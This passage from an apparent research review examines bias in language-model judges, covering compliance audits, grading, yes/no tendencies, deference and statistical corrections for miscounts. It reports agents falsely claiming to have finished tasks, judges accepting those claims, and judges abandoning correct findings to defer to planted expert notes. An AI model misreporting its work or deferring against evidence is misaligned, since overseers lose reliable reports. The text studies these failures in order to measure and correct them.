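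Typically, the agent claimed to have finished the task when it hadn't, and the judge accepted the claim. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. A tendency to agree with asserted claims explains this better than a lenient standard does, because the prompt gave the judges the same strict rule as the human annotators. Under that rule, an answer the agent hasn't obtained or verified on the computer fails even if it happens to be correct. Claims of success are rare in ordinary privacy policies but common in technical documentation that companies write to demonstrate compliance.

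In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), models judged whether edited charts were correct. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, had true negative rates of 64.0% and 69.6%, and three open models had rates between 28% and 55%. After seeing four worked examples, Gemini 3 Pro reached 84.3% and GPT-5.2 reached 82.5%, while the weakest open models barely changed. The stronger models could evidently recognise many of the faults they had first accepted, and probably needed to be shown which faults should make a chart fail.

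### Ten models on the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* is closer to a compliance audit, and its results show leanings towards both yes and no. Companies rarely publish the kind of technical documentation the AI Act requires, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. The model first planned whether and how each system would breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security, and then wrote documentation to fit the plan. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

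Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten language models did the same, with nearly the same instructions. For a model's score m and the experts' median score h on each of n excerpts,

bias = (1/n) × Σ(m − h),

so a positive figure means that the model was more favourable than the experts.

A bias near zero can hide large errors that cancel each other out. The mean absolute error, or MAE, shows the average size of the errors regardless of direction. If U is the average amount per excerpt by which a model scored too high, and D the average amount by which it scored too low, then bias = U − D and MAE = U + D. It follows that

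U = (MAE + bias) / 2 and D = (MAE − bias) / 2.

The bias column below contains the published figures, and the last two columns apply these formulas.

| Model (year of release) | Bias | Too high (U) | Too low (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini (2025) | +0.742 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Grok 3 mini (2025) | +0.492 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +0.458 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | +0.258 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
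| Grok 4 (2025) | +0.242 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | −0.067 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | −0.108 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | −0.150 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| o3 (2025) | −0.192 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | −0.225 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Five models were more favourable than the experts and five were less favourable, but the permissive biases were larger. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest model, scored on average less than a quarter of a point too low. GPT-5's bias was the closest to zero, which is consistent with its mixed errors on the Saudi policies.

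GPT-4o is the clearest case of a lenient standard. Its rank correlation with the experts, which measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the excerpts, was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for GPT-5. It therefore told better documentation from worse about as well as GPT-5, but scored the excerpts almost half a point higher. A model that agreed with everything, or overlooked the breaches, would not have ordered the excerpts so well.

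The instructions included wording to discourage flattery and automatic agreement, so the permissive biases might have been larger without it. Prompting GPT-4o for "harsh" judgements reduced its bias but also its agreement with the experts. Models also had slightly more room to err on the strict side, because 31% of the experts' scores were at the maximum and only 16% at the minimum.

The experts' median is an imperfect reference, though. Compared with their colleagues, one of the six experts leaned towards yes and another towards no, both by more than most of the models leaned from the median. The experts could also look things up, while the models had only the documents in the prompt.

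### Judges that are too strict

More recent models have erred towards strictness in several tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026. These are their makers' fast, cheaper models, and among the newest tested for leniency. The models graded essays, dialogues and answers to questions on scales with several levels. Rao and Callison-Burch report an "offset", the model's average level minus the human raters' average, so a negative offset means the model was stricter than the raters.

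All three models had negative offsets on six of the seven graded collections and slightly positive offsets on the seventh, a set of chatbot replies. The offsets were largest for essays by learners of English, which GPT-5.6 Luna rated about one level too low on a five-level scale, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly as much, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about half a level. Human raters gave 36% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for any of these models. Asking for more reasoning, or using the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not change the number of collections with negative offsets.

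Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, though they call this explanation exploratory. If they are right, the models applied the scale as written and the raters applied a more generous one. The Saudi readers followed a similar convention when they tolerated policies that left out the format.

The study also includes two collections with yes/no criteria. RiceChem is used to judge whether a student's chemistry answer contains particular statements, which is similar to checking a policy for a declaration. HealthBench is used to judge whether a chatbot responds to a health question as doctors think it should.

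| Model | RiceChem: true positive rate | RiceChem: true negative rate | HealthBench: true positive rate | HealthBench: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 70% | 60% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 70% | 77% | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Luna made 100 permissive errors and 82 restrictive ones on RiceChem, but chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about one time in five. On HealthBench it made 32 permissive errors and 88 restrictive ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly leaned towards restrictive errors on RiceChem, with 126 against 70 permissive ones, but was balanced on HealthBench. A fixed preference for one answer would push a model's errors in the same direction in both collections, so the bias depends on the material as well as the model.

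Results from a bank also suggest strictness, although on less evidence. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, checked 11 corporate loan applications at Erste Bank against 36 lending rules. Of the 396 answers, 290 were "compliant", 38 were "non-compliant" and 41 were "policy exception", meaning a deviation that the bank may permit but must record. In most of the other 27 cases, the model reported missing information, mainly because a rule referred to a document that the system didn't have.

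Voboril's impression was that the system tended to flag too much rather than too little, but she and an expert reviewed only selected findings, so there are no error rates to support this. The system also missed two of the 13 exceptions that the bank knew about. In one case it identified the exception but answered "compliant" because the application had already disclosed it. In the other, it could not determine whether the conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an older one.

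### Different judges, same assertions

Two studies from 2026 show how far judges' standards differ on identical material. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), three models from early 2026 judged whether answers to professional questions about office documents stated given assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%.

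Claude and Gemini disagreed on about 22% of the assertions, and their pass rates differ by almost the same amount, so in nearly every disagreement Claude must have said yes and Gemini no. Random mistakes would have produced disagreements in both directions. The models seem to have ranked the answers similarly but set different thresholds for saying yes.

Pass rates varied just as widely between judges in a study from Dialpad, a company that sells customer-support software. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), five judges applied one rubric to 500 simulated conversations for each of 17 models. GPT-5.4's conversations passed 33.8% of the time when GPT-5.5 judged them and 58.6% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did. All five judges still ranked GPT-5.4 first.

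The rubric probably widened this gap. To pass, a conversation had to score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the required procedure and for respecting the company's restrictions, and meet several other conditions. A judge that scored borderline conversations one point lower than the other judges did would therefore fail many more of them.

A company choosing between models may care only about their ranking, but a regulator estimating how many shops comply needs an accurate pass rate. Pass rates alone can't show which judge's rate is correct. Strictness also varies among models from the same maker. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest of Shaik and colleagues' judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest on the AI Act, but Gemini 3 Pro passed more than a third of the faulty charts.

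### The words "yes" and "no"

None of these results shows whether models prefer "yes" to "no", or the reverse. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by wording the same legal question in different ways. The neutral version offers a choice, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void". Other versions are "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" People tend to agree with such statements regardless of their content, and by one estimate the effect is around 10%.

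Braun tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 and found no such tendency. In English, the models answered "no" to direct questions much more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The published counts don't support the part of this conclusion about the word. The table shows how often each model's answer amounted to choosing the first option ("valid" in the example), out of 3,394 English questions. For the question about disagreeing, answering "no" counts as choosing that option.

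| Model | Neutral choice | "Is this...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

A model that preferred the word "no" would choose the first option less often when "no" means rejecting it and more often when "no" means accepting it. The last column should then be the highest, but it is lower than the neutral column for every model, and lower than the "agree" column for all except GPT-4o, where the two are almost equal. Braun compared how often the model answered "no" in the last version with how often it chose the second option in the neutral one, although "no" in the last version stands for the first option.

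The models moved away from the first option however the direct question was worded, which is the opposite of acquiescence. They may tend to reject whatever claim the question contains. The neutral version might also have exaggerated the shift, because it always listed the same option first and models may favour the option they read first. "Do you disagree" is also confusing enough to cause simple mistakes.

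A higher rejection rate improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Mistral Small had wrongly accepted many claims about the confidentiality of agreements, so wording that led it to reject more of them made it more accurate. The same kind of wording made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate on non-compete clauses, where it had wrongly accepted very few.

A larger test from July 2026 found that the direction varies between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 short questions about words such as "might" and "probably". One question states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is no, and a "yes" would be much like finding a declaration in a near miss. They defined

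bias = (accuracy when the answer is yes) − (accuracy when the answer is no),

so that a model which always says "yes" scores +1 and one which always says "no" scores −1.

Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Half of the questions contain a negation, as in "Is it false that...?", but the question in an audit is normally whether something is present. The table therefore gives both the overall bias and the accuracy on questions without a negation for some of the models.

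| Model (year of release) | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 99% | 65% | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 89% | 87% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 67% | 89% | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 98% | 98% | −0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 93% | 39% | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B (2025) | 47% | 73% | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (2025) | 95% | 35% | +0.73 |

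On plain questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes", GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "no", and Claude Opus 4.7 was balanced. Opus's overall lean towards "no" comes entirely from the negated questions, some of which are ambiguous. In a related comparison, Opus answered "yes" to 10% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect that...?" and to 66% of those beginning "Is it not correct that...?" The study treats the two wordings as equivalent, but many English speakers would read the second as an invitation to agree with the statement.

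The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. A model that reasons first, as most do in practice, might lean less towards one answer.

### Approval, deference and leading questions

Many suspect that models learn to say yes during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn sycophancy, a habit of endorsing the user's opinion even when it is wrong.

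That does not obviously lead to permissive judging. An auditor who asks whether a policy mentions copies has expressed no opinion for the model to endorse, and might be more pleased by a "no" that uncovers a violation. The Qwen3 results also fit this explanation poorly, because the 8B and 14B models presumably had similar training but lean in opposite directions.

Direct evidence is scarce and concerns survey questions. A 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues, cited by Hasan and colleagues, tested nine models and found that this kind of training made them less sensitive to wordings that bias people, though more sensitive to other changes. Braun points out that the study used only 176 questions about acquiescence and phrased them ambiguously. A proper test would take texts that strict readers had already judged and compare one model's verdicts on them before and after the training. None of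 these studies did that. Sun and colleagues reduced leniency by training two open models to reject agents' false claims of success, but their result doesn't show what caused the leniency.

Deference to a stated verdict, by contrast, has been tested thoroughly. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, using tools to inspect the results. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

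In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the expert. Using tools did not protect against reversals, and the Claude models changed their verdicts more often in cases where they had investigated for longer.

This deference wasn't permissive overall. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes that it had succeeded. The exception was a set of programming problems, where the agents had usually produced passing tests of their own. A model that defers will be too lenient or too strict depending on whether the note is favourable.

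The wording of the note also mattered. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the model that the agent had made a certain kind of error had a much larger effect than asking it to check for that error. An expert's assertion had more influence than an earlier AI judge's, and "definitely" had more than "might". A note that named a source but contained no assertion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. An ordinary compliance question is a request to check and contains no assertion, so this kind of deference is unlikely to explain many wrong answers to it. The risk is greater when a prompt includes an earlier reviewer's opinion.

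Newer models no longer have some related weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that none of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges showed a bandwagon bias, a tendency to follow what most people supposedly think. Appeals to authority and the emotional tone of an answer still influenced them.

The question may also assume that the text contains the required item. "Where does the policy explain how to request a copy?" presupposes that the policy explains this, and a model may cite the nearest passage instead of rejecting the premise. Hasan and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models tended to accept false presuppositions, but that research did not concern compliance checks. The Saudi prompt had a mild version of this problem because it asked GPT-5 for the relevant heading even when there might not be one. The request can't have had a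 strong effect, because GPT-5 still answered "no" 204 times out of 364.

Braun's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a leading question matters, because it asked both "Do you agree...?" and "Don't you agree...?", the second of which hints at the expected answer. In English, all five models answered "no" less often to the leading version, with GPT-4o's share falling from 58% to 53%. This effect is small compared with that of replacing the neutral choice with a direct question, which raised GPT-4o's share of "no" answers by 26 points.

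## Measuring the bias and correcting the counts

Suppose that 40 of 100 privacy policies declare the right to a copy, and a model judges all 100 with a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 80%. It passes 38 of the 40 policies that declare the right and 12 of the 60 that don't, so it makes 14 mistakes and counts 50 policies as compliant. A stricter hypothetical model that passes 28 of the 40 and 2 of the 60 would also make 14 mistakes, but it would count only 30 as compliant.

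| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive errors | 12 | 2 |
| Restrictive errors | 2 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Someone choosing between the two models on these scores would slightly prefer the lenient one and would not see that it overstates the number of compliant shops by a quarter. Kappa and F1 treat a wrong yes and a wrong no alike. In *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li report an average F1 of 0.94 for a language-model method that looks for 34 kinds of privacy clause. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show whether the method finds too many clauses or too few.

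Language-model judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 combinations of model and settings. On 124 answers where nearly all the combinations agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra was restrictive, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was permissive. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been favouring answers from its own model family.

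Statistics that need no human labels are even less informative about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark short science answers against checklists. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the model's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the mix of answers.

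### Direction and threshold

The simplest measure of direction is the signed bias:

signed bias = (permissive errors − restrictive errors) / number of texts.

It is +0.10 for the lenient model and −0.10 for the strict one. The ratio of permissive to restrictive errors is 6 for the lenient model and 1/6 for the strict one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the share of all errors that are permissive, which is 86% for the lenient model and 14% for the strict one. Neither the ratio nor the share shows how many errors there are, so both should be reported with the error count.

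All three measures depend on how many of the texts comply. If θ is the share that meet the requirement, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, the expected signed bias is

(1 − θ)(1 − TNR) − θ(1 − TPR).

For the lenient model this is zero when 80% of policies comply, and above that share the same model would look strict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this balance point for any judge:

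θ = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR).

Below it the raw count is too high, and above it too low.

The formula helps explain why GPT-5's counts in the Saudi study were almost right on retention, deletion and complaints. Its error rates on those questions put the balance point at about 44%, and the human readers found declarations in 47% of cases. With the same error rates, GPT-5 would have reported about 14% in a market where only 10% of policies had the declarations.

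A judge can also make many permissive errors for two different reasons: it may be poor at telling good texts from bad, or it may tell them apart well and demand too little before saying yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence, that the judge says yes when this amount exceeds a threshold, and that the evidence follows a bell curve for good texts and another of equal width for bad ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the two standard measures. In the terms used here they are

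d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The ability to discriminate, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and it is 0 for a judge that guesses. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves, so a negative value means leniency and a positive one strictness.

For the lenient model, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 2.49 and c is −0.40. The table adds the strict model and applies the same formulas to published error rates from the studies of code feedback and clinical notes. For the typical code-feedback judge, the table uses rates of exactly 96% and 25%, the limits that Jain and colleagues give for most of their models.

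| Judge | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model (invented) | 95% | 80% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Strict model (invented) | 70% | 97% | 2.36 | +0.65 |
| Code feedback, typical judge | 96% | 25% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Code feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Clinical notes, asked only about support | 91% | 10% | 0.06 | −1.31 |
| Clinical notes, asked about omissions too | 68% | 40% | 0.21 | −0.36 |

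Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same d′ as the typical judge, so its higher true negative rate apparently reflects only a stricter threshold. The longer instruction for the clinical notes also mainly moved the threshold. Fox and colleagues found the same for new wording, voting and automated prompt search, none of which made the judge usefully better at finding omissions.

The theory simplifies how judges work. Real evidence need not follow two equal bell curves, and a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, which is a problem with small samples. But *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the separation between c and d′ roughly holds for language models. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was at ceiling or floor, attempts to shift the models' response bias reliably moved c in all 14 and d′ in only three. Reordering the answer options alone moved c by 0.78 on average, nearly twice the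 lenient model's entire bias. Error rates measured with one prompt therefore don't apply to another.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows a model's two rates can work backwards from its count to the true one. The method dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The model's yeses come from two sources, texts that comply and texts that don't, so the share it passes is

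p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ(TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR),

and solving for θ gives

true share = (observed share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the lenient model, this is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, the correct share. The formula corrects only the overall share and doesn't show which 12 of the 50 policies that passed don't comply.

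It works much less well for a judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%. That judge would pass about 83 of the same 100 policies, and dividing by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21 multiplies every inaccuracy by almost five. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

where n is the number of texts the model judges, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failing and complying texts that people have labelled to measure its rates. The intervals below come from this formula, with 100 labelled texts of each kind. (Their published interval adds small-sample adjustments.)

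| | TPR 95%, TNR 80% | TPR 96%, TNR 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model passes | 50% | 83% |
| Corrected share | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected share if the TNR estimate is five points too low or too high | 36% to 44% | 21% to 52% |
| 95% interval, 100 policies judged | 25% to 55% | 0% to 83% |
| 95% interval, 10,000 policies judged | 33% to 47% | 14% to 66% |

With the weaker judge, an auditor who had checked 100 policies would know almost nothing about how many comply. Running the judge on 10,000 policies costs little but helps only up to a point, because its error rates remain uncertain. More human labels would reduce that uncertainty. To decide which texts to label, Lee and colleagues start with about ten that meet the requirement and ten that don't, estimate the error rates roughly, and then label more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the lenient model, about 147 of 200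 labels should go to policies that lack the declaration. Finding those policies also takes work, because someone has to read each policy to know whether the declaration is missing.

### When the rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing (TPR + TNR above 1), that the human labels are correct, and that its TPR and TNR are the same on the labelled texts as on the rest. The last assumption is the riskiest when near misses cause the errors.

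Suppose that 24 of the 60 failing policies in the first example are near misses, and that the model accepts half of these, which accounts for its 12 permissive errors, and rejects every policy that is silent about copies. In another industry, 40 of 100 policies also comply, but only six of the failing ones are near misses. The model now passes 38 + 3 = 41 policies, close to the true count of 40. Correcting with the error rates from the first example gives (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 28%, which is far too low.

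In the Saudi figures, correcting GPT-5's count for copies using its rates measured on retention, deletion and complaints would have given about 31 policies. The raw count was 32 and the human readers' count was 50, so the correction would have moved the estimate slightly further from the human count.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in comparisons between two models' exam answers. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Applying the judge's rates for one model to both can make the better model look worse, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it did so with high apparent confidence. Lee and colleagues show that the correction tolerates a change in the share of good answers as long as the judge's two rates stay fixed. Fiedler's finding is consistent with theirs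 because it concerns cases where the rates change. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each group before using the same rates for all of them.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by a small number. People label a random sample of the very texts under study, and the estimate is

human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample),

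where λ is a weight that researchers choose to reduce the variance. Suppose people read 100 of 1,000 policies and find that 42% comply, while the model passes 54% of that sample and 50% of all 1,000. With λ = 1 the estimate is 42 + (50 − 54) = 38%. In Fiedler's simulations this method held up much better with poor judges. Its weakness, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that it becomes biased if the labelled texts differ in their mix from the rest. An auditor who can draw a random sample from the policies under study probably has little reason to prefer the older correction. It is more useful when the labels come from an earlier audit and there is good evidence that the rates haven't changed.

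Published uses of the correction still rely on that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often peer reviewers make similar points, using a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The researchers measured the model's rates on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs and resampled both sets of data 10,000 times to calculate intervals. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the rates apply to pairs of human reviewers, because all the labelled pairs involved AI reviews. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of clinical notes from three commercial products, thresholds tuned on test notes did not transfer to the products' own notes.

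The formula cannot correct a count of zero, because there is nothing to scale up. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where the automatic check reported no defects in one batch of conversations.

### Near misses and deleted sentences

Random samples of real policies work for measuring a judge's rates but may contain few of the texts that mislead it. To expose the bias, a researcher can build texts whose correct answer is known in advance.

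Zhu did this with 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Each missing statement had a 65% chance of being replaced by a near miss, a sentence on the same subject with different content, and was otherwise simply left out. An earlier, easier version was useless for studying errors because models from the same family scored almost perfectly on it.

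Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected 0.1% of those present. Of its 85 errors, 84 were permissive, an imbalance that its overall error rate of 4.7% does not show. Its d′ of about 4.3 means it distinguished present from absent statements very well, and its c of about −0.9 means it was still strongly biased towards yes. The exact values of both depend on a single restrictive error.

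One answer about refrigerators shows that near misses aren't the only cause of undeserved credit. The answer stated that evaporation releases heat into the interior, which is backwards, and the model correctly did not count this as the statement about heat absorption. But the model gave credit for a statement about an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. The answer did say that expansion cools the refrigerant, and the model may have inferred the valve from that.

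The errors were also concentrated, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of them, so rewriting a few criteria might help more than changing the judge. However, the statements appeared word for word in the answers, which makes them easier to find than in a real policy. Zhu also left out 30 of the 210 answers because the model's output for them was unusable.

A deletion test starts from a real text that meets the requirement and removes only the decisive sentence. Length, headings and vocabulary stay almost the same, so a judge that relies on them will give the same answer twice. (This is the reverse of deleting the rule and keeping the text.) For a policy on copies, a set of four versions might look like this (the example is invented):

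| Version | Change to the policy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None; it contains "You can ask us for a copy of your personal data." | yes |
| Deletion | Remove that sentence | no |
| Near miss | Replace it with "You can view your personal data in your account." | no |
| Control | Remove a sentence about delivery times | yes |

A judge is permissive if it answers yes to all four and restrictive if it answers no to all four. If it answers yes to the near miss and no to the deletion, the related right is causing the wrong answer. The control shows whether cutting text, whatever the text says, changes its answer.

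Somebody has to reread each shortened policy, because the declaration may still appear elsewhere in it. One of the Saudi policies stated retention periods in a dozen places, so removing one sentence would have left the correct answer unchanged. The correction formula requires error rates from texts like those in the audit. Rates from a set of near misses don't qualify, because the researcher decides how many near misses to include, but they do help to diagnose a judge or compare two prompts.

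### When the reference readers disagree

Every measure so far treats the human labels as correct. In the AI Act test, the legal experts' agreement was 0.651 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Marino and colleagues call this too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one with a bias of −0.917 points on the five-point scale and the other with +0.600. A model that matched the other experts would look almost a point too lenient compared with the first and more than half a point too strict compared with the second.

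Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them anyway, to avoid excluding people after seeing their answers. Taking the median score limits the influence of one unusual reader but doesn't resolve a real disagreement. Three experts gave one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, and the median of 5 makes a model that agreed with the first expert look badly wrong.

The reference readers can also be wrong. In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked labels that GPT-5.1 had assigned to statements in privacy policies. One evaluator labelled each statement without seeing the model's label. Where the two labels differed, a second evaluator chose between them without knowing which was the model's.

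For statements about user rights, the first evaluator and the model agreed on 80 of 100 categories, and the second evaluator preferred the model's answer in 17 of the 20 disputes. The model's answers did better by a statistically significant margin on four of the 17 kinds of label, where chance alone would produce about one significant result. The human answers did slightly better on some labels, such as the type of data collected, but never by a significant margin.

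These results don't show that the model would be as reliable at deciding whether a policy lacks a right. The evaluators saw only statements that the model had already extracted, so the test couldn't detect statements the model had missed. The evaluators were two of the researchers and, as in the Saudi study, they reviewed only the disagreements.

Readers' mistakes can make a model appear more permissive than it is. Suppose that the readers in the first example overlooked a declaration in four of the 12 policies they counted as passed in error by the lenient model. The true number of compliant policies is then 44 and the model's true negative rate is 86%, but the correction would still return 40 because it reproduces the readers' standard, including their oversights. Readers who are as lenient as the model cause the opposite problem by hiding its permissive errors.

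### Votes and regression

Taking the majority answer from several models can reduce permissive bias or make it worse, because voting amplifies whatever most judges tend to do. If three judges each reject 80% of failing texts and err independently, their majority rejects 90%. If each rejects 25%, the majority rejects 16%. Jain and colleagues found something similar with 14 judges of code feedback, whose majority rejected 19.2% of the invalid items.

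The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback from each of six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. The veto was also less affected by missing votes, which had raised the majority vote's largest error to 14.8 points before they repaired the data.

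Even so, the veto rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates were good mainly because these errors cancelled out. With about 7.5% of the feedback invalid, it wrongly accepted roughly five of every 100 items and wrongly rejected roughly four. If half of the feedback had been invalid, the same veto would have overstated the valid share by about 32 points. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number for the veto.

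A more aggressive veto wouldn't solve this. At least 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them. Only about 58% of the valid items were approved by all 14, so letting a single judge reject an item could throw out up to 42% of the good feedback.

Shared errors of this kind are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 entailment questions that 100 people had each answered. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

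k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. These shared errors weren't mainly permissive, as about half consisted of seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. Some of the questions had also divided the human annotators, so "wrong" there means disagreeing with the majority.

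Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and found that the errors in a model's repeated votes were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Combining judges works better when they err in different directions. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different models' ratings of how toxic or how positive a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by more than a third. Averaging can't help on code feedback, where nearly all the judges err in the same direction.

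Jain and colleagues' second method uses the judges' error rates instead of counting votes. For each model i that wrote feedback and each judge j, it assumes

share passed = gᵢ × TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − TNRⱼ),

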